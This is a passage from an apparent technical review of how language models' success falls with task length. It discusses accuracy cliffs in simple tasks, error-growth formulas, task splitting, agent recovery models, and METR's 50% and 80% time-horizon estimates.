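In the letter task, the model replaces each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and the last letter of the alphabet with the first. With an alphabet of A to D, "CAD" becomes "DBA". The alphabets had 4, 9, 13 or 26 letters. The model can work on each letter without looking at the others. In the addition task, the model adds two numbers with the same number of digits, and a carry can link one digit to the next.

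The third task, from quantum mechanics, is multiplying Pauli strings. A Pauli string is a row of the symbols I, X, Y and Z, and two strings multiply position by position according to a small table. For example, X times X is I, while X times Y is Z with a factor of i, the square root of −1. The factors from all positions multiply to give the phase, which is always 1, i, −1 or −i. The model therefore has to keep a running value while it writes out the symbols. The researchers scored the answers both with and without the phase.

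Hou and colleagues tested five models from 2025 without code execution or web access. They usually posed 100 problems at each length and counted an answer only if all of it was correct. The table gives the 50% horizons from their fitted curves, with a dash where they didn't test a model.

| Model | Letters (13-letter alphabet) | Digits in addition | Pauli positions, with phase |
|---|---|---|---|
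| GPT-5 | 167 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

Across all 19 curves, the horizon ranges from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits. These lengths are tiny compared with the models' context windows, so running out of context can't explain the failures.

The models' ranking depends on the task. Grok 4 had a longer horizon than Claude Sonnet 4 on the letter task and a much shorter one on addition. Both Gemini models failed sooner with the four-letter alphabet than with the larger ones, although that alphabet has the fewest replacements to remember. Strings made from four letters are more repetitive, which may make it harder for a model to keep its place.

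The models answered ten problems in each reply, which complicates the results. Answers in the same reply tended to be right or wrong together. For Pauli strings, 100 problems carried only as much information as about 20 independent ones, and the researchers widened their error bars to allow for this. Batching also meant that a model given 20-letter problems had to write 200 letters in each reply. If errors depend on the length of the whole reply, the same models might have longer horizons when they receive one problem at a time.

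### How steep the curves are

With a constant error rate, success falls from 80% at 0.32 times the 50% horizon to 20% at 2.32 times it, a span of exactly twice the horizon. The fall was shorter in all 19 measured curves, between 0.61 and 1.55 times the horizon, so they all have an accuracy cliff in the sense used here.

Hou and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a formal comparison, which scored each formula on how closely it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. Their own formula scored better than the constant-rate formula on every curve by at least 35 points, on a scale where statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. The analysis excludes unreadable replies, which made up 0% to 9% of each model's replies and occurred mostly at long lengths. Counting them as failures would change the horizons by at most 5%.

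The curves rule out a single independent error rate that holds at every length. They don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that errors at different steps aren't independent, because errors within a 50-letter answer could still be independent of one another if each letter is more likely to be wrong than in a 10-letter problem. A mixture of easy and hard problems can't be the cause of the cliff, because the hard problems would fail early and the easy ones would survive, making the curve flatter than an exponential. Self-conditioning is an unlikely cause, since an answer fails at its first mistake, though a mistake in one problem could affect the next problem in the same reply.

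### A base error rate and its growth

Hou and colleagues describe each curve with two numbers. If N is the length of the task, the chance of a fully correct answer is

S(N) = exp(−b N a^(N−1))

Here b is the base error rate, for a task of one step, and a is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. The average error rate per step in a task of length N is about b × a^(N−1). If a is 1, the rate is the same at every length and the formula is the ordinary exponential. The fitted values of a lie between 1.003 and 1.10.

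Suppose b is 0.001 and a is 1.05. At 53 steps, 1.05⁵² is 12.6, so the exponent is 0.001 × 53 × 12.6, or 0.67, and the success rate is 51%. At 54 steps it is 49%. The horizon is therefore about 53 steps, compared with 693 for a constant error rate of 0.1%. Applying pⁿ to this horizon gives an error rate of 1.3% per step, which is the right average for a 53-step task but 13 times the base rate.

The next table compares this system with two improved versions.

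| System | 50% horizon | Success at 10 steps | At 30 steps | At 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.001, a = 1.05 | 53 | 98.5% | 88% | 34% |
| b halved to 0.0005 | 64 | 99.2% | 94% | 59% |
| a lowered to 1.025 | 86 | 98.8% | 94% | 77% |

Halving the base rate adds only about ten steps to the horizon, although it would double the horizon if the error rate were constant. At 5% growth per step, the error rate doubles every 14 steps, so a slightly longer task cancels the gain. Doubling the horizon by lowering the base rate alone would require cutting it to about one twenty-seventh of its value. Reducing the growth from 5% to 1.8% per step would also double the horizon.

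Short tests barely separate the three systems. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing the systems in the first two rows would take about 3,000 problems per system at 10 steps, but only about 60 problems per system at 60 steps. The two improved systems do equally well at 30 steps. The system with the lower base rate is more reliable on shorter tasks, and the one with slower growth is more reliable on longer tasks.

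The formula doesn't show where in an answer the errors fall. In the original system, every step of a 53-step task might have a 1.3% risk of error. Or the risk might depend only on the step's position, rising from 0.1% at the first step to about 4.3% at the last. Both possibilities give the same share of correct answers at every length. Telling them apart would require scoring each letter by its position, as Sinha and colleagues did for running sums.

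### Why the horizon is better established than the two parameters

Hou and colleagues fitted three other formulas that allow a cliff: one with a term in N², a stretched exponential (in which N is raised to an adjustable power), and a logistic curve. Like the researchers' own formula, each has two adjustable parameters. The stretched exponential fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves, the researchers' own formula on 3, and the logistic curve on 2. These formulas differed far less in fit from one another than from the constant-rate formula.

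Yet the formulas gave nearly the same horizons, with a typical difference of 6% and a maximum of 15%. This is because each formula has two parameters, which are enough to put the drop at the right length and give it about the right steepness. The data determine that part of the curve well, since the success rate changes fastest there. The formulas differ mainly where the success rate is near 100% or near zero, and a sample of 100 problems contains few failures or few successes.

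In the worked example, the base rate depends heavily on the choice of curve. A stretched exponential and a logistic curve can both match the original system's 80% point at about 37 steps and its 50% point at about 53. For one-step problems, the failure rate is 0.1% under the original formula, 0.0002% under the stretched exponential, and about 1% under the logistic. These rates would be hard to tell apart with a test of 100 one-step problems, although the highest is about 5,000 times the lowest.

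The two parameters also trade off against each other within a single formula. A base rate of 0.00165 with growth of 4% gives the same horizon of 53 steps as 0.001 with 5%, and a similar curve. A claim that a new model has a lower b or a lower a therefore needs much more evidence than a claim that its horizon is longer. (The researchers also give a shortcut for locating the cliff, 1 + ln(1/b)/ln(a), but this isn't the 50% horizon. In the example it gives 143 steps, where success would be practically zero.)

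Tests well beyond the horizon would help to choose between formulas. With the same 50% horizon, Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula with two directions of error predicts 16% success at twice the horizon, while the formula with b and a predicts practically none.

### Possible causes

Hou and colleagues interpret the cliff using a spin glass, a model from the physics of magnets. In this model, each position in the answer is like a small magnet that points up if it is correct and down if it is wrong. The prompt pulls all the magnets up, while random links between pairs of them disturb their alignment. The number of pairs grows with the square of the answer's length, so in long answers the disturbance outweighs the pull.

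This model describes the cliff but doesn't establish what causes it. The result depends on assuming that each link keeps its strength as the answer gets longer. If links instead weaken as the system grows, which is the usual convention in physics, the model has no cliff. Its links also work in both directions, whereas a language model's later output can't affect what it has already written. The researchers acknowledge all of this and say that the mechanism remains an open question.

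Raju and Netrapalli attribute the model's small inaccuracies to its attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They suggest that on repetitive tasks the model gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. To test a remedy, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, so that each digit carried a label for its place. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This fits their account, but using polynomials also changes the method of multiplication, which might have helped for other reasons.

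Raju and Netrapalli clearly failed to fit only one accuracy curve, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, which was erratic. When they told the model to use a digit-by-digit method, the curve became regular. They suspect that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. If so, the original curve mixed several error rates, and no single pair of parameters could describe it. The same problem could affect other task-length curves.

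### A steeper cliff in counting

Newer models have cliffs too, and on one task the cliffs are much steeper. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. They took 296 measurements, treating reasoning on and reasoning off as separate measurements of a model. For each, they found a 50% horizon, the length at which exact answers stopped being the majority. The median horizon was 50 items and the highest was 627.

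Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within about a tenth of the horizon. With a constant error rate, the same drop would take twice the horizon. The measured steepness is approximate because each scan posed only one problem per length, and two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference.

In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, not the start of the collapse. Slips and collapse therefore seem to be separate kinds of failure, so a model could make fewer slips without collapsing any later, or vice versa.

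Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond the cliff, 32 were exactly 100 too low. A model that occasionally skipped an item would usually be off by a few, so these errors don't look like accumulated small miscounts either.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used about 224 times as many tokens but made no difference to the median horizon, whereas it greatly lengthened the horizon for running sums. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. In a running sum, the model can match each subtotal to a word, but when the items are identical, it can't tell which one a note refers to. The horizon also depends on seemingly trivial details such as the separator. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did.

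### Splitting a task into parts

If the error rate grows with the length of a task, shorter tasks should have lower error rates. Hou and colleagues therefore tried dividing a long task into k equal pieces, prompting the model separately for each and then having it join the results. Their formula predicts that all the pieces will be correct with probability

exp(−b N a^(N/k − 1))

The base rate b stays the same, and only the exponent of a changes, because each piece has N/k steps instead of N. In the worked example, if joining the pieces causes no errors, the horizon rises from 53 steps to 87 with two pieces and 114 with three. With one step per piece, as in MAKER before voting, the growth disappears and the horizon is 693 steps.

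If the error rate were constant, splitting the task would not change the horizon, because the number of steps to get right stays the same. An increase in the horizon is therefore a second kind of evidence, along with the shape of the curve, that the error rate is not constant.

The researchers tested splitting on Pauli strings. With the phase included, Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon, taken directly from the measured success rates, rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The fitted curve put the original horizon at 89. Joining the pieces caused almost no loss, since the final answer was right at least 99.5% of the time when all the pieces were right.

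Of the results considered so far, splitting is the clearest case of a longer horizon with an unchanged base error rate. Replacing the model may change both. Voting keeps the same model but reduces the share of wrong steps that the system accepts. Splitting uses the same model and the same multiplication rules, with no second attempt at any step. Pro's chance of getting every piece right was also within 3% to 6% of what its original curve predicted for pieces of that length, so the result can be explained without assuming that the model became better at tasks of a given length.

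Splitting the long task lowers its average error rate because each position then belongs to a shorter task. Applying pⁿ to the horizons before and after the split would give an error rate per position of 0.86% for the whole task and 0.51% for two pieces, as if the model itself had become more accurate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less. Its horizon rose from 39 positions to 71 and 77 when the phase didn't count, but the gain largely disappeared when it did. Even when all the pieces were correct, Flash joined them wrongly 18% of the time with two pieces and 24% with three. It made no such errors when the phase didn't count, so the difficulty was in combining the phases. Flash also copied the problem correctly into three pieces only 76% of the time, and it got all the pieces right less often than its original curve predicted.

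Splitting a task can lengthen one horizon and shorten another if joining the pieces sometimes fails. If the worked example is split into two pieces and joining them fails 18% of the time, the 50% horizon still rises from 53 steps to about 78. But the success rate can't exceed 82%, even on very short tasks, and the 80% horizon falls from about 37 steps to 17. Splitting would improve this system only on tasks longer than about 42 steps.

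Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, make a similar argument about long inputs. They distinguish between errors within pieces, errors in joining the pieces, and information lost because one piece depends on another. If a single model's losses grow faster than linearly with input length while the loss per piece stays bounded, splitting the input must work better beyond some length. In their experiments with 2024 models, weaker models working on pieces sometimes beat GPT-4o reading the whole text at once.

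Pauli strings are unusually easy to split into pieces because each position is independent of the others and only the phase has to be combined. Finding the second-smallest number in a long list takes more care. That number might be the smallest in its own piece, so Xu and colleagues had each worker return the two smallest numbers in its piece. Long additions would need a similar adjustment, because a carry from one piece changes the answer in the next.

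## Agents scored step by step

The copying, counting and arithmetic tasks in the last two sections had steps fixed in advance. An agent that repairs software or searches the web chooses its own steps and can sometimes undo a mistake. Several studies from 2026 followed tool-using agents through their tasks, and some report that agents fail more often than compounding errors would predict, or that they get worse as a run goes on. Both claims depend on how the researchers counted steps and which steps they compared.

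### Five studies of long runs

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they thought a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) or very long (more than 120 minutes). Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds.

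*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) uses four artificial tasks that a simulator can check exactly. In three of them, the agent receives a series of instructions, such as changes to several account balances. In the fourth, ToolQA, it follows a chain of nodes and has to inspect each one to find the next.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting extra steps or joining separate tasks. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a model compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 128-bit code, through a chain of 196 tool calls. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through failed runs by teams of agents.

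| Study | Systems | Runs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanal and colleagues | 10 open-weight models | 23,392 | Whole tasks and subtasks, mostly by program |
| Mittal | 9 models, 1.2 to 671 billion parameters | 10,664 | Whole tasks and single steps, by simulator |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude 4 variants | Over 3,100 | Whole tasks; a language model labels the causes of failure |
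| Pai and Xian | gpt-oss-120b | 105 with the main provider | Every call, against a reference |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 6 multi-agent systems | 95, all failed | Origin and spread of an error, by a language model |

All five papers appear to be preprints. The HORIZON paper cites a disclosure rule of the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, which suggests it was submitted there but doesn't show that the conference accepted it. Pai and Xian mark their counts as provisional.

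### Whether success falls faster than compounding predicts

With the simpler scaffold, the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* completed on average 76.3% of short tasks, 59.8% of medium ones, 50.5% of long ones and 52.1% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so a model that completes short tasks with probability p should complete long ones with probability p⁴. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% for long ones, but it completed 22%.

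The averages seem to show the opposite, but comparing them is also unfair, because raising an average to the fourth power gives a lower figure than averaging the fourth powers. Here, 0.763⁴ is about 34%, well below the 50.5% that the models achieved. To see the effect, suppose one model completes every short task and another completes half. Their average is 75%, and 0.75⁴ is 32%. Applied to each model separately, the formula predicts 100% and 6% on long tasks, an average of 53%.

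The next table applies the formula to each model separately. The last column gives the length ratio at which a constant error rate would exactly fit the model's two results.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed | Ratio that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% | 3.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% | 3.2 |
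| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% | 3.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% | 5.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.8 |

The predictions average 46%, so averaging over models explains about 12 of the 17 points between 34% and 50.5%. Eight of the ten models still did better than the formula predicts. One of the two exceptions, GLM-4.5 Air, is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists its success rates as 91% on short tasks and 77% on long ones, which would put it above the prediction too.

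These comparisons depend on the assumption that long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones. A long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one. If the ratio of steps were also six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would drop to 19%, and even this model would do better than predicted. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If long tasks had only twice as many steps as short ones, nine of the ten models would do worse than predicted.

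The time groups don't simply measure the number of steps. Average success was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones, which a constant error rate can't produce if very long tasks have more steps. The average also combines kinds of work with very different results. In software engineering, partial credit fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

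Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline they claim to positively correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs have none, so success becomes more likely, as in the earlier example of 1,000-token answers. If there is a real shortfall, it must have another cause, such as harder steps in longer tasks.

Limits on the runs could also cause a shortfall, because they probably end long tasks more often than short ones. The software stopped any agent that used more than 120,000 input tokens or made the same call three times within six steps. A scaffold that gave models a place to store notes cut Kimi K2.5's partial credit on long and very long tasks from 0.85 to 0.71 and didn't help any of the other models.

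HORIZON controls the kind of task better, because it lengthens existing tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that success dropped sharply beyond a certain level of extension in all four domains. But the number of steps a level adds varies. One level might add one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and two or three filters to a database task. Where each level adds another separate task, compounding alone would reduce a 70% success rate to 49%, 34% and 24% at the next three levels. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a steep drop in success across levels doesn't establish an accuracy cliff.

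### New errors and inherited errors

Mittal reports that success follows an ordinary exponential decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which suggests a constant hazard. But he finds that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and concludes that the hazard rises during a run.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because step accuracy can also fall when agents carry an old mistake forward, as with the wrong counts in Serval's test. Suppose a run has 30 steps and a constant hazard of 2% per step, and every step after the first error counts as wrong. Average accuracy is 90% in the first third and 60% in the last. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, so inherited errors probably account for part of the drop he measured. To find out whether the hazard rose, he would have to measure the error rate at each step only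 among runs with no earlier error.

His ToolQA results fit the exponential curve badly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four steps, 87% of the time on eight steps and 13% on sixteen. At a constant error rate, 87% at eight steps would fall to 76% at sixteen. Judging by the reported rates, there were only about 15 runs at each length, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 13%. Some other results are erratic, such as Qwen2.5-7B's scores of 7% on four steps and 33% on sixteen. Replies that the software couldn't read as valid actions, which occurred in 21% of runs across the study, may have contributed.

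Average reliability can be misleading here too. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But if every step independently had a 0.61 chance of success, only 2% of eight-step tasks would succeed (0.61⁸). The projections make sense only as averages over models and tasks with very different error rates, some close to zero.

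The MD5 study separates new errors from inherited ones more cleanly. Ordinary code did the calculations, and the model had to call it in the right order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. Pai and Xian compared every call with the correct sequence, so they could find the first mistake and confirm that the later ones followed from it. The most common first mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round of the algorithm.

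Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, or 62%. Assuming a constant error rate, this implies an error rate of 0.25% per call and a 50% horizon of about 280 calls. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced an answer. If they all count as failures, the success rate is 20%, the error rate is 0.82% per call and the 50% horizon is 84 calls. This second estimate is too pessimistic because some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers stopped, but leaving out every run that looped or stopped early makes the agent seem more reliable than it was.

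The errors were also unevenly spread. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the algorithm's 64, and no successful run did. A constant error rate describes such failures poorly, even if it happens to give the right overall success rate.

In the MD5 study, the horizon also depended on what the scaffold kept between calls. When the scaffold removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model was unchanged, so a developer could greatly lengthen its horizon by changing only the scaffold. In the running sums, however, thinking models performed well even with their earlier reasoning deleted.

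### How recovery lengthens the horizon

The first section introduced a three-state model of recovery by Wang, Wen and colleagues. Let q be the chance per step that a clean run becomes contaminated, r the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean again, and b the chance that it fails permanently. If Cₙ and Xₙ are the chances that a run is clean or contaminated after n steps, then

Cₙ₊₁ = (1 − q)Cₙ + rXₙ

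Xₙ₊₁ = qCₙ + (1 − r − b)Xₙ

The chance that the run has survived is Cₙ + Xₙ. The table keeps q at 3% and b at 5%, the paper's illustrative values, and changes only r.

| Recovery per step, r | Half of runs have erred by step | 50% horizon | Survival at 100 steps | Error rate inferred from pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 44 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 23 | 63 | 31% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 23 | 85 | 44% | 0.8% |
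| 25% | 23 | 153 | 64% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 23 | 268 | 77% | 0.26% |

First errors arrive equally early in every row, but the horizon grows sixfold and the inferred error rate falls to a sixth.

When r is well above q and b, the chance of permanent failure settles at roughly qb/(q + r + b) per step. Starting from r = 25%, halving q would lengthen the horizon from 153 steps to about 290, and doubling r would lengthen it to 268. We therefore can't tell from a longer horizon alone whether q fell or r rose.

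Counting errors can make the better system look worse. Over the first 100 steps, a run with no recovery becomes contaminated 0.95 times on average, compared with about 2.2 times if r is 25%, because a run that recovers can go wrong again. The horizon also depends on how success is defined. If a run has to be clean at the end, not just alive, the horizon is 23 steps without recovery and about 132 with it.

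In this model, the share of errors that the agent eventually repairs is r/(r + b), which is 83% if r is 25%. Real agents seem to do much worse. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counts 66 recoveries from 201 errors on web tasks, or 33%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps. If q and b stay the same, r must be 2.5% for the share to be 33%, and the horizon is then about 53 steps instead of 44. Using a single value of r is a simplification, because recovery times vary. In *When to Intervene?*, the typical recovery took two steps, but the slowest on web tasks took 48.

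In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, no response fully removed the error they traced. They selected only failed runs, and an agent that recovers fully is more likely to succeed, so this result doesn't show that the recovery rate is zero. Even these runs contained some recoveries from earlier errors. In 11 of 88 runs, the traced error came later than the step that human reviewers had marked as the decisive mistake, and in most of those 11, the marked step was a real error that the agents had already repaired.

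### Why late steps can look worse

Suppose an agent does equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks take 10 steps, and it gets 99% of those steps right. Hard tasks take 50 steps, and it gets 90% of those right. Its accuracy on each kind of task stays the same from step to step, and a mistake doesn't end the run. Averaged over all tasks, accuracy is 94.5% in the first 10 steps and 90% from step 11 onwards, because only the hard tasks are still going. A plot of accuracy against step number would show a decline even though the agent hadn't deteriorated.

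Retries can strengthen this effect. They lengthen the runs with the most errors, which then contribute the most late steps.

The same problem affects comparisons between steps that follow a success and steps that follow a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks. Of GPT-4's edits, 90.5% eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next edit harder, as self-conditioning would suggest, but edits after a failure are also more likely to involve difficult code. They cite stronger evidence from repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it.

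Mittal's comparison between thirds largely avoids this selection problem because each run contributes steps to both thirds. Inherited errors better explain the decline he found. The MD5 runs also avoid the selection problem, since they all carry out the same algorithm. Khanal and colleagues, however, compare different tasks at each length. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask. They interpret this as evidence that errors are correlated, but the opening subtasks of very long tasks may have been harder.

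When a language model scores an agent's steps, its accuracy can also depend on the length of the run. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of agents' steps. On the longest quarter of runs, they were 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate at judging single steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at locating the first error. A change in the measured error rate late in a run may therefore come partly from the judge. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked HORIZON's judge against a person on only 40 failed runs, too few to show whether it is equally reliable at every length.

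Selection can also make an agent seem to improve as a run goes on. If a run ends at its first failure, hard tasks drop out early and the late steps come mostly from easy tasks. The average hazard then falls even if it is constant within every task. This possibility complicates estimates of hazard from METR's data.

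## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR records only whether an AI agent passes or fails a whole task, not individual steps, so its data can't directly show how often the agent makes a mistake. The data do show how success falls as tasks get longer, and METR uses that curve to estimate two horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. The gap between them indicates how reliable the agent is on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

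### How METR builds a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To set the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

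The professionals start without knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire might finish in two hours. The measure doesn't include the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also excludes tasks that split easily into independent parts, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the letter-replacement task that Hou and colleagues used is very short, however long the string.

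Each agent usually attempts each task six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

The odds of success are (h/t)ᵝ, where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2ᵝ. If β is 1 and h is an hour, the odds are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, 2 to 1 on a 30-minute task and 1 to 1 on a one-hour task.

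METR did not derive this curve from a theory of failure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, calls the logistic "a convenient functional form". On its data, a curve in which success declines exponentially with human time gave nearly the same ranking of models.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% success rate at that length doesn't give it an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A horizon can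 therefore lengthen because a model learns to do tasks it could never do before, with no change in how reliably it does the others.

### METR's figures in 2026

METR introduced the current suite in January 2026 and used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. Alexander Barry explains in a note published by METR (2026) that the software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

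After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

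METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

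### Why a longer 50% horizon doesn't settle reliability on shorter tasks

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. If the chance of failure were the same for each additional minute of task length, the 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons | Constant hazard, same 50% horizon |
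|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

The measured curve is much flatter than the curve for a constant hazard. It predicts nine failures per hundred five-minute tasks, compared with about one under a constant hazard, but far more successes on 16-hour tasks.

The slope accounts for the difference. Setting the success rate to 80% in METR's formula gives

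80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.5, β is about 0.58. Suppose an earlier model had half the 50% horizon, about 2 hours 25 minutes, but the same 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its β would be about 0.83, and it would complete 94% of five-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 would then have double the earlier model's 50% horizon, but it would be no more reliable on 27-minute tasks and slightly less reliable on five-minute tasks.

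Barry separated the 50% horizon from short-task reliability even more clearly by taking Opus 4.6's results and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon dropped because, without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper and so reached 50% at a shorter task length.

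The logistic curve is especially sensitive to such failures because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If it predicts 99.9% and the model achieves 90%, the fit has to become much flatter. Occasional failures on easy tasks are real and matter to users, but they shouldn't add three hours to an estimate of how long a task the model can complete.

### Whether 80% horizons have kept pace

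In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it was nearly eleven times as long. For Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes the 50% horizon about ten times as long. At face value, the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, yet METR describes the two trends as very similar. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's method but agrees that the rate of improvement is similar, while stressing that the 80% horizons are much shorter.

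The wider gaps may come mostly from noise in the estimated slopes. Barry found that curves with one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, which is roughly the same fivefold gap as in the original paper. A shared slope forces both horizons to grow at the same pace, so this fit can't prove that they do. But if recent models had much flatter curves than older ones, separate slopes should have improved the predictions.

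If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every four months and the 80% horizon is one fifth as long, it reaches any given length nine or ten months after the 50% horizon does. Many uses require far more than 80% success. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, while a constant hazard rate with the same 50% horizon would put it at about 4 minutes.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether they will. He is right that the expectation is untested. The 80% trend is some evidence for it, but failures at the 99% level may have different causes, such as misread instructions or faulty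 tools, and may become rarer at a different rate.

### What the choice of statistical model changes

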